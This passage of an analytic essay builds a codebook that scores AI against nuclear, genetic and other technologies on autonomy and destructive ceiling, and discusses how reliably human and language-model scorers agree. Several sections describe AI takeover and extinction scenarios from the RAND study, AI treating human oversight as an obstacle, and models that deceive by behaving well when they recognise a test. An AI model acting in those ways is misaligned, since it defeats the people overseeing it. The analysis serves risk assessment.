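### The scores

| Technology | Autonomy | Main reason |
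|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | The grid needs constant staffing and only delivers power |
| Internet | 0 | It carries what people and programs send, and engineers keep it running |
| Nuclear technology | 0 | Weapons need an order and power stations need operators |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | Engineered organisms reproduce, but most depend on people to survive |
| Encryption | 0 | It scrambles a message when somebody runs the program |
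| AI (normal-technology scores) | 1 | It plans steps within a task, but people set the goals and keep control |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | It will soon act for long periods, copy itself and build its successors |

The internet's score of 0 excludes the worms that spread on it, because they are a separate unit of analysis. The normal-technology score for AI is arguably one point too low for late 2026, because some deployers already let agents work with very little human review. Adding the point for independence would raise AI's score to 2.

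That change would not affect the ranking. Genetic engineering scores 1 and the other four cases score 0, so any AI score from 1 to 4 puts genetic engineering one point closer to AI than the others. If AI scores 4, for example, it is three points from genetic engineering and four from the rest.

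## Scoring the destructive ceiling against nuclear and biological weapons

The destructive ceiling, the last of the six attributes, is the greatest harm a technology could cause, however unlikely. Scorers can disagree about it without noticing, because "could" has at least three meanings. One scorer may consider the worst harm so far, another the worst that known mechanisms allow, and another the worst that anyone can conceive.

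Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities so far. A large nuclear war could starve billions of people through mechanisms that scientists can model, and in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, fallout kills everyone. Genetic engineering has killed individual patients in gene therapy trials, but an engineered pathogen could cause a pandemic. Most deaths blamed directly on AI have also been individual ones, such as that of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, but some researchers fear that AI could end humanity.

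The codebook needs intermediate levels as well as the two ends of the scale.

| Score | The most people one event could kill |
|---|---|
| 0 | A few dozen |
| 1 | Thousands |
| 2 | Up to a few million |
| 3 | Tens or hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Billions, or enough to threaten human survival |

The three meanings of "could" then produce very different scores.

| Standard | Nuclear technology | Genetic engineering | AI |
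|---|---|---|---|
| Worst so far | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst that known mechanisms allow | 4 | 4 | 1 to 4, depending on the scorer |
| Worst that anyone can conceive | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On past harm, AI matches genetic engineering and scores as two points less harmful than nuclear technology. On the worst conceivable harm, all three tie. Mixing these standards can make AI look much safer or much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Comparing AI's past harm with a future nuclear war makes AI look four points safer, the largest gap the scale allows. Comparing an imagined AI catastrophe with Hiroshima makes AI look two points more dangerous.

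The codebook should score every technology's destructive ceiling using only known mechanisms. A mechanism counts as known if each step has happened before or follows from well-tested science. This rule can miss dangers that nobody has worked out yet. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A careful scorer applying the rule that week would have given nuclear technology a very low ceiling.

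### From two cities to a worldwide famine

Wellerstein (2020) explains in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* that estimates of the deaths cluster around two totals. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 110,000. In 1977, a group of Japanese and international scientists estimated about 210,000, partly because they included people the earlier count missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no good reason to think an average of the two would be more accurate. Either total gives nuclear weapons a score of 2 for the worst harm so far.

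A future nuclear war could kill far more people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a 2022 study that combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. In the study's simulation of the larger war, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly. Burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years, and the calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90%. Hunger causes most of the deaths, many of them in countries that took no part in the war. The study assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

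Scientists disagree about whether so much soot would rise high enough. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests affect their judgement but accepts that the uncertainties are real. A Los Alamos study found that much less soot would spread after a war between India and Pakistan. Its model left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and in later simulations that included this heat, the smoke rose much higher. The study also doesn't directly test the estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, which would start many more fires.

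Congress ordered an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Without doing any new modelling, the reviewers traced the steps from detonation to fire, smoke, cooling, crop failure and human response, and found that the uncertainty grows with every step. It is greatest for the fires and for how ecosystems and people would respond. They also noted that some studies assumed countries would use their entire arsenals, whereas about half is more likely. Their scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the 2022 study. That might not halve the cooling, because more smoke makes less difference once most of the sunlight is blocked.

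This dispute could change nuclear technology's score by only one point. Even if no famine followed, it would still score a 3 because of the 360 million direct deaths.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, or roughly 18 to 90 million people. It was a natural disease, so it doesn't count as harm from genetic engineering, but it shows how deadly a virus can be. A disease can be much deadlier in a population that has never been exposed to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after European colonists arrived.

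Estimates for accidents and attacks are less certain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a risk assessment in which a natural influenza strain escapes from a laboratory and kills between 4 million and 80 million people. *No Place to Hide?* puts the direct deaths from a global biological catastrophe at tens to hundreds of millions or more, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. More people could die if health care and food supplies collapsed.

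These figures support a score of 3. A 4 depends on engineered agents that are worse than anything in nature. In 2024, for example, leading biologists called for a halt to research on creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that immune systems would not stop such bacteria and that natural predators would not eat them. The 4 for genetic engineering is less secure than the 4 for nuclear technology because about 12,000 nuclear warheads already exist and mirror bacteria do not.

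### When AI helps people use existing weapons

AI could contribute to a catastrophe by helping people use existing weapons or by causing harm through its own actions. In the first case, its destructive ceiling is that of the weapon. If a chatbot helps terrorists make a pathogen, the pathogen is no deadlier than if a biologist had helped them.

Giving AI a 4 on these grounds would count the same deaths twice, once under genetic engineering and once under AI. It would also guarantee that the two technologies match on this attribute, because one score was copied from the other. By the same reasoning, electricity would get a 4, because Oak Ridge could not have enriched uranium without it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a similar point in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They observe that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier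 for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, but that governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons.

To avoid double counting, a codebook can count harm towards a technology's ceiling only if that technology does the damage itself or acts without any person having decided to cause the harm. An AI that launched missiles on its own would count under both AI and nuclear technology. If an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for an attack and a president then ordered a launch, the deaths would count only under nuclear technology. Some scorers will find the second result odd, but it avoids counting the same deaths twice.

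AI's help still matters under this rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability that people are building into biological research, cyber operations and military decisions, where it changes how dangers arise and interact. Most of that effect is on how likely a disaster is, or how many people could cause one. AI would raise the ceiling itself only if it helped people invent something worse than they could have made without it. This is close to Tucker's test of whether a technology adds to existing dangers.

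Experts disagree about how much current models help beginners with biology. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that it was still uncertain whether the danger was real or hypothetical. Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that it was real and that flawed safety assessments were creating a false sense of security. They think these assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people are supposed to gain only by working in a laboratory. If written instructions can replace more of that skill than assessors assume, a model that gives good instructions is more dangerous than their assessments indicate.

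Brent and McKelvey's examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a counterexample, at least for biology, because it tried and failed to make a weapon from anthrax, although it did carry out deadly attacks with nerve agents. Neither case is conclusive, because the Norwegian worked with chemicals, which are more predictable than living organisms, and Aum Shinrikyo had no AI to consult when something went wrong.

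Testing a model's knowledge of biology doesn't show whether it would help a beginner make a biological weapon, because the beginner may not be able to carry out what the model correctly describes. Better evidence would come from giving harmless laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, one with AI and one with only the internet, and comparing how many succeed. A large difference would mean that more people could make a biological weapon, but it wouldn't change the maximum destruction the weapon could cause. Such studies therefore hardly affect the score for destructive ceiling, though they matter a great deal for estimating the probability of an attack.

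### When AI acts on its own

In the 2024 RAND report, Vermeer observed that scenarios for catastrophes involving AI lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones. Analysts could describe a war in which states fired hundreds or thousands of warheads and caused a nuclear winter. The criticism is fair, but the detail in a scenario reflects how well people understand a danger and doesn't measure how large it is.

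Vermeer then led a RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that tried to supply the missing detail, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this by finding one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

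| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Possibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Possibly, but not with carbon dioxide | The AI would have to produce huge amounts of stronger greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it |

The team concluded that even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. It also found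 that a few hundred million tons of the strongest greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The team thinks none of these outcomes could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective and gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and to keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all these requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

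The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI beyond human control could hunt for isolated survivors indefinitely. This weakens the argument that remote communities would save the species, but it assumes that people have already lost control for good, which is the step sceptics doubt most.

RAND's first condition, that the AI has extinction as an objective, is also open to question. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that pursues some other goal, treats human oversight as an obstacle and changes the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. Such an AI could cause extinction without aiming to. It would still need to control physical systems and keep going without people, so this objection removes only one of the four conditions.

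A technology that could kill billions of people scores 4, even if it could not cause extinction. RAND's doubts that nuclear weapons could cause extinction therefore do little to lower the ceiling for an AI that can act on its own. Those doubts would matter more if scorers reserved a 4 for technologies that could kill everyone. Nuclear technology would then drop to 3, while genetic engineering would keep its 4 because RAND considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat.

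AI's destructive ceiling also depends on its autonomy. Two of RAND's four conditions, having its own objective and operating without people, are forms of autonomy, so a scorer who gives AI 4 for autonomy will tend to give it a high ceiling too. The two attributes are still distinct across technologies, because a nuclear weapon has a high ceiling and no autonomy. For AI, though, a scorer's belief that it will become autonomous can raise both scores.

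### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang class AI with catastrophic dual-use technologies because of three threats: rival states, terrorists and loss of control. They write that superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all mental work, is more than a new weapon because it could speed up all future military innovation. If only one country had it, that country might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They imagine AI that finds nuclear submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locates mobile missile launchers, or makes missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

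Most of these inventions would cause harm by making nuclear war more likely or by letting one country dominate the rest. Deaths in a nuclear war already count under nuclear technology, but a scale based on deaths doesn't capture the harm of domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns of a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow because AI watched everyone. A codebook could record that danger in a note, since there is no sensible way to convert it into a number of deaths. The ceiling for loss of control depends on the same disputed steps as RAND's scenarios.

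Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison, partly because AI has many more uses and chips are harder to control than enriched uranium. They add that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance. They conclude that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all".

Only the argument about strategic value bears much on the destructive ceiling, and it doesn't concern casualties. A technology can also kill many people without being a weapon, as the Chernobyl reactor showed. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The AI Frontiers article is mainly about governance, and recommends bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization rather than an International Atomic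 Energy Agency for AI. That advice could be right even if AI's ceiling is very high.

### Evidence that could lower a ceiling

A single discovery can raise a technology's destructive ceiling, as the nuclear chain reaction did, but a long period without disaster doesn't lower it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is a reason to think nuclear war is less likely in any given year, but not that it would kill fewer people.

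Scorers should lower a ceiling if research shows that a step in the mechanism behind it would fail. For example, better fire models might show that most soot from burning cities would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027, and scorers should revisit the nuclear score then.

Defences can also lower a technology's destructive ceiling. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term toll of a nuclear war would depend heavily on how food production adapted, and suggests field trials that simulate a nuclear winter. If such trials showed that farmers could grow enough food in the cold and dark, the famine estimates would have to be lowered.

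Another way to lower the ceiling is to remove the means of destruction. The world has cut its nuclear stockpile from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but what remains is enough for a 4, and further deep cuts might only bring the score down to 3. In the smallest war modeled in the 2022 study, 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs killed 27 million people directly and left 255 million without food. Lowering the ceiling for genetic engineering would be harder, because the danger lies partly in knowledge, which nobody can remove.

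For AI, useful evidence would show that a system can't meet one of RAND's four conditions. The ability to deceive is hard to rule out, since a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. Physical independence is easier to check. Data centres still depend on people to run power stations, make replacement chips and repair equipment, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This dependence is good evidence against scoring current systems 4 on the extinction test, although a system could kill a great many people before its own power failed. The evidence would weaken if robots ran the mines, factories and power stations, and the codebook should list that change as a reason to score AI again.

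### The scores

| Technology | Destructive ceiling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | Shocks and electrical fires usually kill a few people at a time |
| Internet | 1 | An attack through it could disrupt hospitals, water or power |
| Nuclear technology | 4 | A large war could kill billions, mostly through famine |
| Genetic engineering | 4 | Engineered pathogens could be worse than any natural pandemic |
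| Encryption | 1 | Criminals can use it to lock hospitals and other essential services out of their own data |
| AI (normal-technology scores) | 1 | A failure could cause a serious industrial accident, but people keep control of anything more dangerous |
| AI (transformative scores) | 4 | A system that escaped human control could kill billions through its own actions |

The 0 for electricity excludes deaths from losing it. A months-long blackout could kill huge numbers of people, but only because they depend on electricity. The internet's score is more debatable, since an attacker might use the internet to cause such a blackout. A scorer who expects such attacks to succeed on a national scale could choose 2.

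The normal-technology score for AI allows for accidents like the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. An AI system controlling a similar plant might make a comparable mistake.

Electricity scores 0 for destructive ceiling, the internet and encryption score 1, and nuclear technology and genetic engineering score 4. AI would therefore match the internet and encryption if it scored 1, and nuclear technology and genetic engineering if it scored 4. A scorer who counted the destructive ceilings of existing weapons as AI's own would have to give it a 4 even on the normal-technology view.

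## Checking whether different scorers agree

Many of the scores for AI and the comparison cases depend on judgement, so a forecaster needs to know whether other people would give the same scores. Inter-coder reliability measures how much independent scorers using the same codebook agree beyond what chance would produce. Low reliability suggests that the rules or the evidence leave too much open to interpretation. Scores can still be wrong when reliability is high, because scorers can share a mistake.

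### Why 80% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose two scorers rate ten technologies yes or no on dual use. Each says yes to nine and no to one, but they say no to different technologies, so they agree on eight of the ten, or 80%. But two people who each said yes at random 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases, with both saying yes in 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both saying no in 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

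κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

The scorers may have been careful despite the negative result. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that kappa falls when one category dominates, even if the coding is good. Almost every technology is dual use, so the attribute hardly varies, and these ten cases can't show whether the scorers can tell dual-use technologies from others. Autonomy has the same problem. If two scorers give four of the comparison cases 0 and disagree only about whether genetic engineering deserves 0 or 1, they agree 80% of the time, but kappa is exactly 0.

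Kappa handles only two scorers and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of scorers, for ordered levels and for tables with gaps:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same technology, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole table. One version of alpha squares the gap between two scores, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4. For the yes-or-no example, alpha is −0.06.

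Under Krippendorff's usual cut-offs, an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative. These cut-offs, which *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applied to 46 language models, are hard to meet. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean independently classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their alpha reached 0.80 for one study and the tentative range for two more. In four studies where one label was rare, they agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha was below 0.45. They had no training or practice round, and most of the published articles described the rules only roughly, so a prepared team would probably do better.

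### A procedure for scoring technologies

Agreement depends most on the written rules. For one of the 14 tasks, deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may have helped, since they were classifying the same texts a second time, but it can't explain why most of the recent language models also agreed with them more closely under the new rules.

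Scorers should then practise on technologies that won't be in the comparison, such as railways and aircraft carriers, discuss where their scores differ and revise the rules. After that, they should score independently. The practice cases need to cover the whole scale, or the team will repeat the problem of the nine yeses.

Outcomes are harder to hide because scorers already know, for example, that nuclear weapons spread to few countries. The organiser can still give them a file of evidence that stops at a fixed date, with the technology's name removed where possible. Scorers also shouldn't see the distances until they have finished scoring.

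The published results should include every scorer's original scores and a separate alpha for each attribute. If the scorers later settle their differences, the results should show the agreed scores beside the originals, but alpha should still be calculated from the originals. Six technologies are too few for a stable alpha. Nakamura and colleagues note that even with 100 texts, changing a single label can change alpha substantially when most texts have the same label. A team could test its codebook on several dozen technologies, including Vaynman and Volpe's 24 weapons technologies, and still use only five in the comparison.

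### Experts who use the same scale differently

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has faced these problems on a large scale. It relies on more than 4,200 experts, about five of whom rate each country in each year. For one question, they rate freedom from political killings from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). A 2 means that killings happen "occasionally" and a 3 means that there are "a few isolated cases", so two experts who know the same facts may choose different scores.

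*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project allows for this. The model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom, which each expert perceives with some error and then turns into a score using personal cut-off points. A strict expert needs to see more freedom than a lenient one before giving a 3. The model uses all the ratings to estimate the true levels, each expert's cut-offs and the typical size of each expert's errors, and it gives more weight to the more reliable experts.

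Plain averages are inadequate, as the scores for the Netherlands show. With the experts' average scores and ordinary margins of error, the ranges for the years of Nazi occupation overlap with those for the years before and after, but the model's estimates clearly separate the occupation from the other years.

Most experts know only one country well, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or an unfree country. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries with no name or date. Everyone can rate a vignette without special knowledge, so differences in the ratings reflect how people use the scale. V-Dem writes the vignettes to fall near the boundary between two levels. In 2018 it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the vignettes, mostly because experts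 put them in inconsistent orders.

Technology scorers could use vignettes too. A vignette for autonomy might describe software that runs a warehouse for a week, plans its own steps and asks a manager before spending money. If one scorer gives it 1 and another gives it 2, and the same gap appears when they score today's AI agents, they probably agree about the agents but interpret the scoring rule differently. The fault here is in the codebook, which denies the independence point to a system that needs approval for each action but doesn't cover one that needs approval for a few.

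The full V-Dem model needs far more ratings than a few technologies can supply. V-Dem treats consecutive years in which no expert changes a score as a single observation, because counting each year separately would make the experts look more reliable than they are. For the same reason, agreement about electricity at ten different dates should not count as ten successful tests of a codebook.

### Whether gloomy experts give gloomy scores

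Adjusting for strict and lenient experts doesn't help if all of them lean the same way. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) argued that this may have happened with democracy. Expert ratings showed a worldwide decline, but more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, showed little change over the previous decade. Coder bias could explain the difference, but so could leaders turning to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. Little and Meng later replied to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, saying that they had wanted to provoke debate about measurement, not settle the question.

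Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the bias explanation on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working in 2024. Of these experts, 88% thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before one about their own country. If pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own countries, this group should have rated their countries lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

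The survey also asked whether restaurants in the expert's country had improved. Experts who had just thought about global democracy were 0.08 less positive about restaurants, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate global trends from the subject they know. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error for democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. Changing the order of two questions may also have little effect on a belief that an expert has held for years.

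People scoring AI may have equally strong expectations. A team could copy the experiment by asking half its scorers to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before they score and the other half afterwards. It could also compare judgements with measurements for attributes that have both, such as diffusion speed and capital intensity.

### Hazard ratings that include AI

Psychologists have asked people to rate technologies on shared attributes since the 1970s. To learn why the public and experts judged risks so differently, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they were. The ratings tended to fall along two dimensions, which *High impact low probability events* describes as "dread risk" (catastrophic and frightening) and "unknown risk" (new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm). However, *Public health crisis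 as a stress test* found that ratings of Covid-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always divide this way.

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible risks, including AI and older technologies such as nuclear energy and vaccination. Each of 2,360 people rated 20 of the risks on nine attributes, from 1 to 7. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.95 for the attributes and 0.995 for a separate question about how risky each item was.

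These published reliability figures cover AI and past technologies scored together, but they are weak evidence of how far expert scorers would agree on AI's generality or autonomy. The raters were members of the public without a codebook, and they finished in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Only a few of the nine attributes, such as whether a risk kills one person at a time or many at once, resemble the destructive ceiling. The figures also describe the average of about 47 people's attribute ratings for each item. By the standard formula for combining raters, a reliability of 0.95 for 47 people implies only about 0.3 for one, so the average of three scorers would be less reliable than the published figures.

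Hazard ratings also show how a general feeling can affect every score. In Hussain and colleagues' data, a single dimension accounted for most of the variation across the nine attributes and was closely related to overall riskiness. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares academic experts' views of AI with the public's, notes a consistent finding that people see useful technologies as safer. A scorer who admires AI might therefore give it a lower score for destructive ceiling without evidence.

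### Language models as scorers

Language models can apply a codebook to hundreds of technologies in minutes, and on many tasks they match people. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 14 tasks to 13 models. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 among the humans and, for every model but the oldest, 0.47 to 0.64 between the model and the humans. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the texts that divided the humans. However, *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that when coding descriptions of rituals and other customs, seven models agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features studied.

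Those tasks supply a text to read, whereas scoring a technology, like scoring a country, requires the scorer to draw on general knowledge. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave two models V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated about 80% of the countries as less democratic than V-Dem's experts did, while Meta's Llama 3.1 rated 97% as more democratic. Both models came close to the experts on countries where the experts agreed. They were furthest off where help would have been most useful, on countries where the experts were divided.

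*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the test with three newer models, all cheap or mid-sized. Their scores had correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o. These correlations may overstate the newer models' ability, because V-Dem had published its scores before developers trained the models, which may have memorized them. All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which would be a problem for scoring AI, whose scores change quickly. When models score nuclear technology, their knowledge of how it turned out could also affect the results.

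Models disagree even more about AI itself. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) gave nine models identical instructions to rate how much an AI assistant could help with the tasks in British jobs. The share of jobs they rated as highly exposed to AI ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, though they ranked the jobs much more similarly. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites a similar test in which three leading models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels for US work tasks. Its own three models agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. Older models also judged tasks to be less exposed than their successors did in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025).

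Distances between technologies depend on the scores themselves as well as their order. If a model scores every technology one point too low, the distances stay the same, but if it underrates only AI, the technology closest to AI may change. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than people did and used less of the scale. If models use less of the scale when scoring technologies, the technologies will look more alike.

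Using several models helps less than using the same number of independent scorers, because the models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They estimate that n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were individually much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

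These problems can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks with many combinations of models and instructions, and the resulting labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. People should still assign the final scores, and models are most useful for testing a codebook. When several capable models disagree about a technology, people should reread that entry because the rule may be unclear.

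### Facts, definitions and the future

Two scorers can differ by three points for different reasons, which need different remedies. The organiser can usually find the reason by asking both to score again using the same definition, and then to give separate scores for today and for a later date.

| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The gap closes when both use the same rule | One scorer measures diffusion by people, the other by hours of work | Rewrite the rule and score again |
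| Facts | The gap remains, and both can name evidence that would close it | Whether AI helps beginners carry out laboratory work | Get the evidence, and use a range until then |
| The future | They agree about today but not about the later date | Whether AI will soon build its own successors | Keep separate scores for each expectation |

Vaynman and Volpe's final check, on alternative definitions, would catch some disputes early. It also seems feasible for scorers to judge the present and the future separately. V-Dem's experts were less gloomy about the coming decade than about the last one, and their expectations were only weakly related to how they had scored their own countries.

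A disagreement between scorers can have more than one source. A person who expects AI to transform the economy through a few bold companies has a reason to define diffusion by those companies. Using the same definition makes the scores comparable, but the scorers may still disagree about which definition suits the forecast.

### Two camps and the average nobody believes

Averaging works when scorers are estimating the same thing and their errors partly cancel out. Weidmann and colleagues found that the average of their pessimistic and optimistic models' scores was much closer to the experts' scores than either model's scores alone. But they could tell only because they had the experts' scores for comparison. Averaging two pessimistic models, or two optimistic ones, would not have produced the same improvement.

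Scorers of AI may instead fall into two camps that expect different futures. Suppose half give AI a 1 for destructive ceiling, the same score as the internet and encryption, and half give it a 4, the same as nuclear technology and genetic engineering. The average is 2.5, a score that nobody gave AI and that none of the historical technologies has. It is 1.5 points from each of these four technologies.

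More scorers wouldn't help, because a thousand people split the same way would still average 2.5, and the tiny margin of error would make that figure look precise. V-Dem's model isn't designed for this case either. It assumes that every expert perceives one true level and that differences in how they use the scale are fairly modest, so it could treat a real dispute about the future as a difference between strict and lenient scorers.

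The organiser should therefore look at the spread of scores before averaging them, and check whether the same people group together at one end of the range on several attributes. If they do, each camp needs its own row of scores, with the number of scorers beside it. A language model asked simply to score AI may also blend the two camps, so it is better to ask it for each camp's scores separately. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that imitating one expert, a particular group and a whole spread of opinion are different tasks.

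## The normal-technology and transformative views as rival sets of scores

In April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project set out the transformative view's reasoning in detail with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor did the same for the normal-technology view with "AI as Normal Technology". The two groups have since debated many times and written a joint statement of what they agree on.

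### Obstacles outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the obstacles to AI's use lie outside the technology, so even self-improving AI could not remove them by redesigning itself.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learned from experience. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours because it could practise against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them collect better driving data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.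 Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, which AI may have to learn one workplace at a time.

They also doubt that AI will escape control by becoming more intelligent. They think the relevant measure is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained mainly from their tools. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI and people who also have AI. They expect such people to keep up in most kinds of work, though not in chess, where fast calculation decides the result.

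Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerously literal-minded AI would reveal its flaw long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument is good for systems that fail openly, but weaker for a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They also want defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter may still stop the email.

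"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI accidents with those of nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Accidents at the power stations did most of their harm locally and turned the public against nuclear power.

### AI that removes its own obstacles

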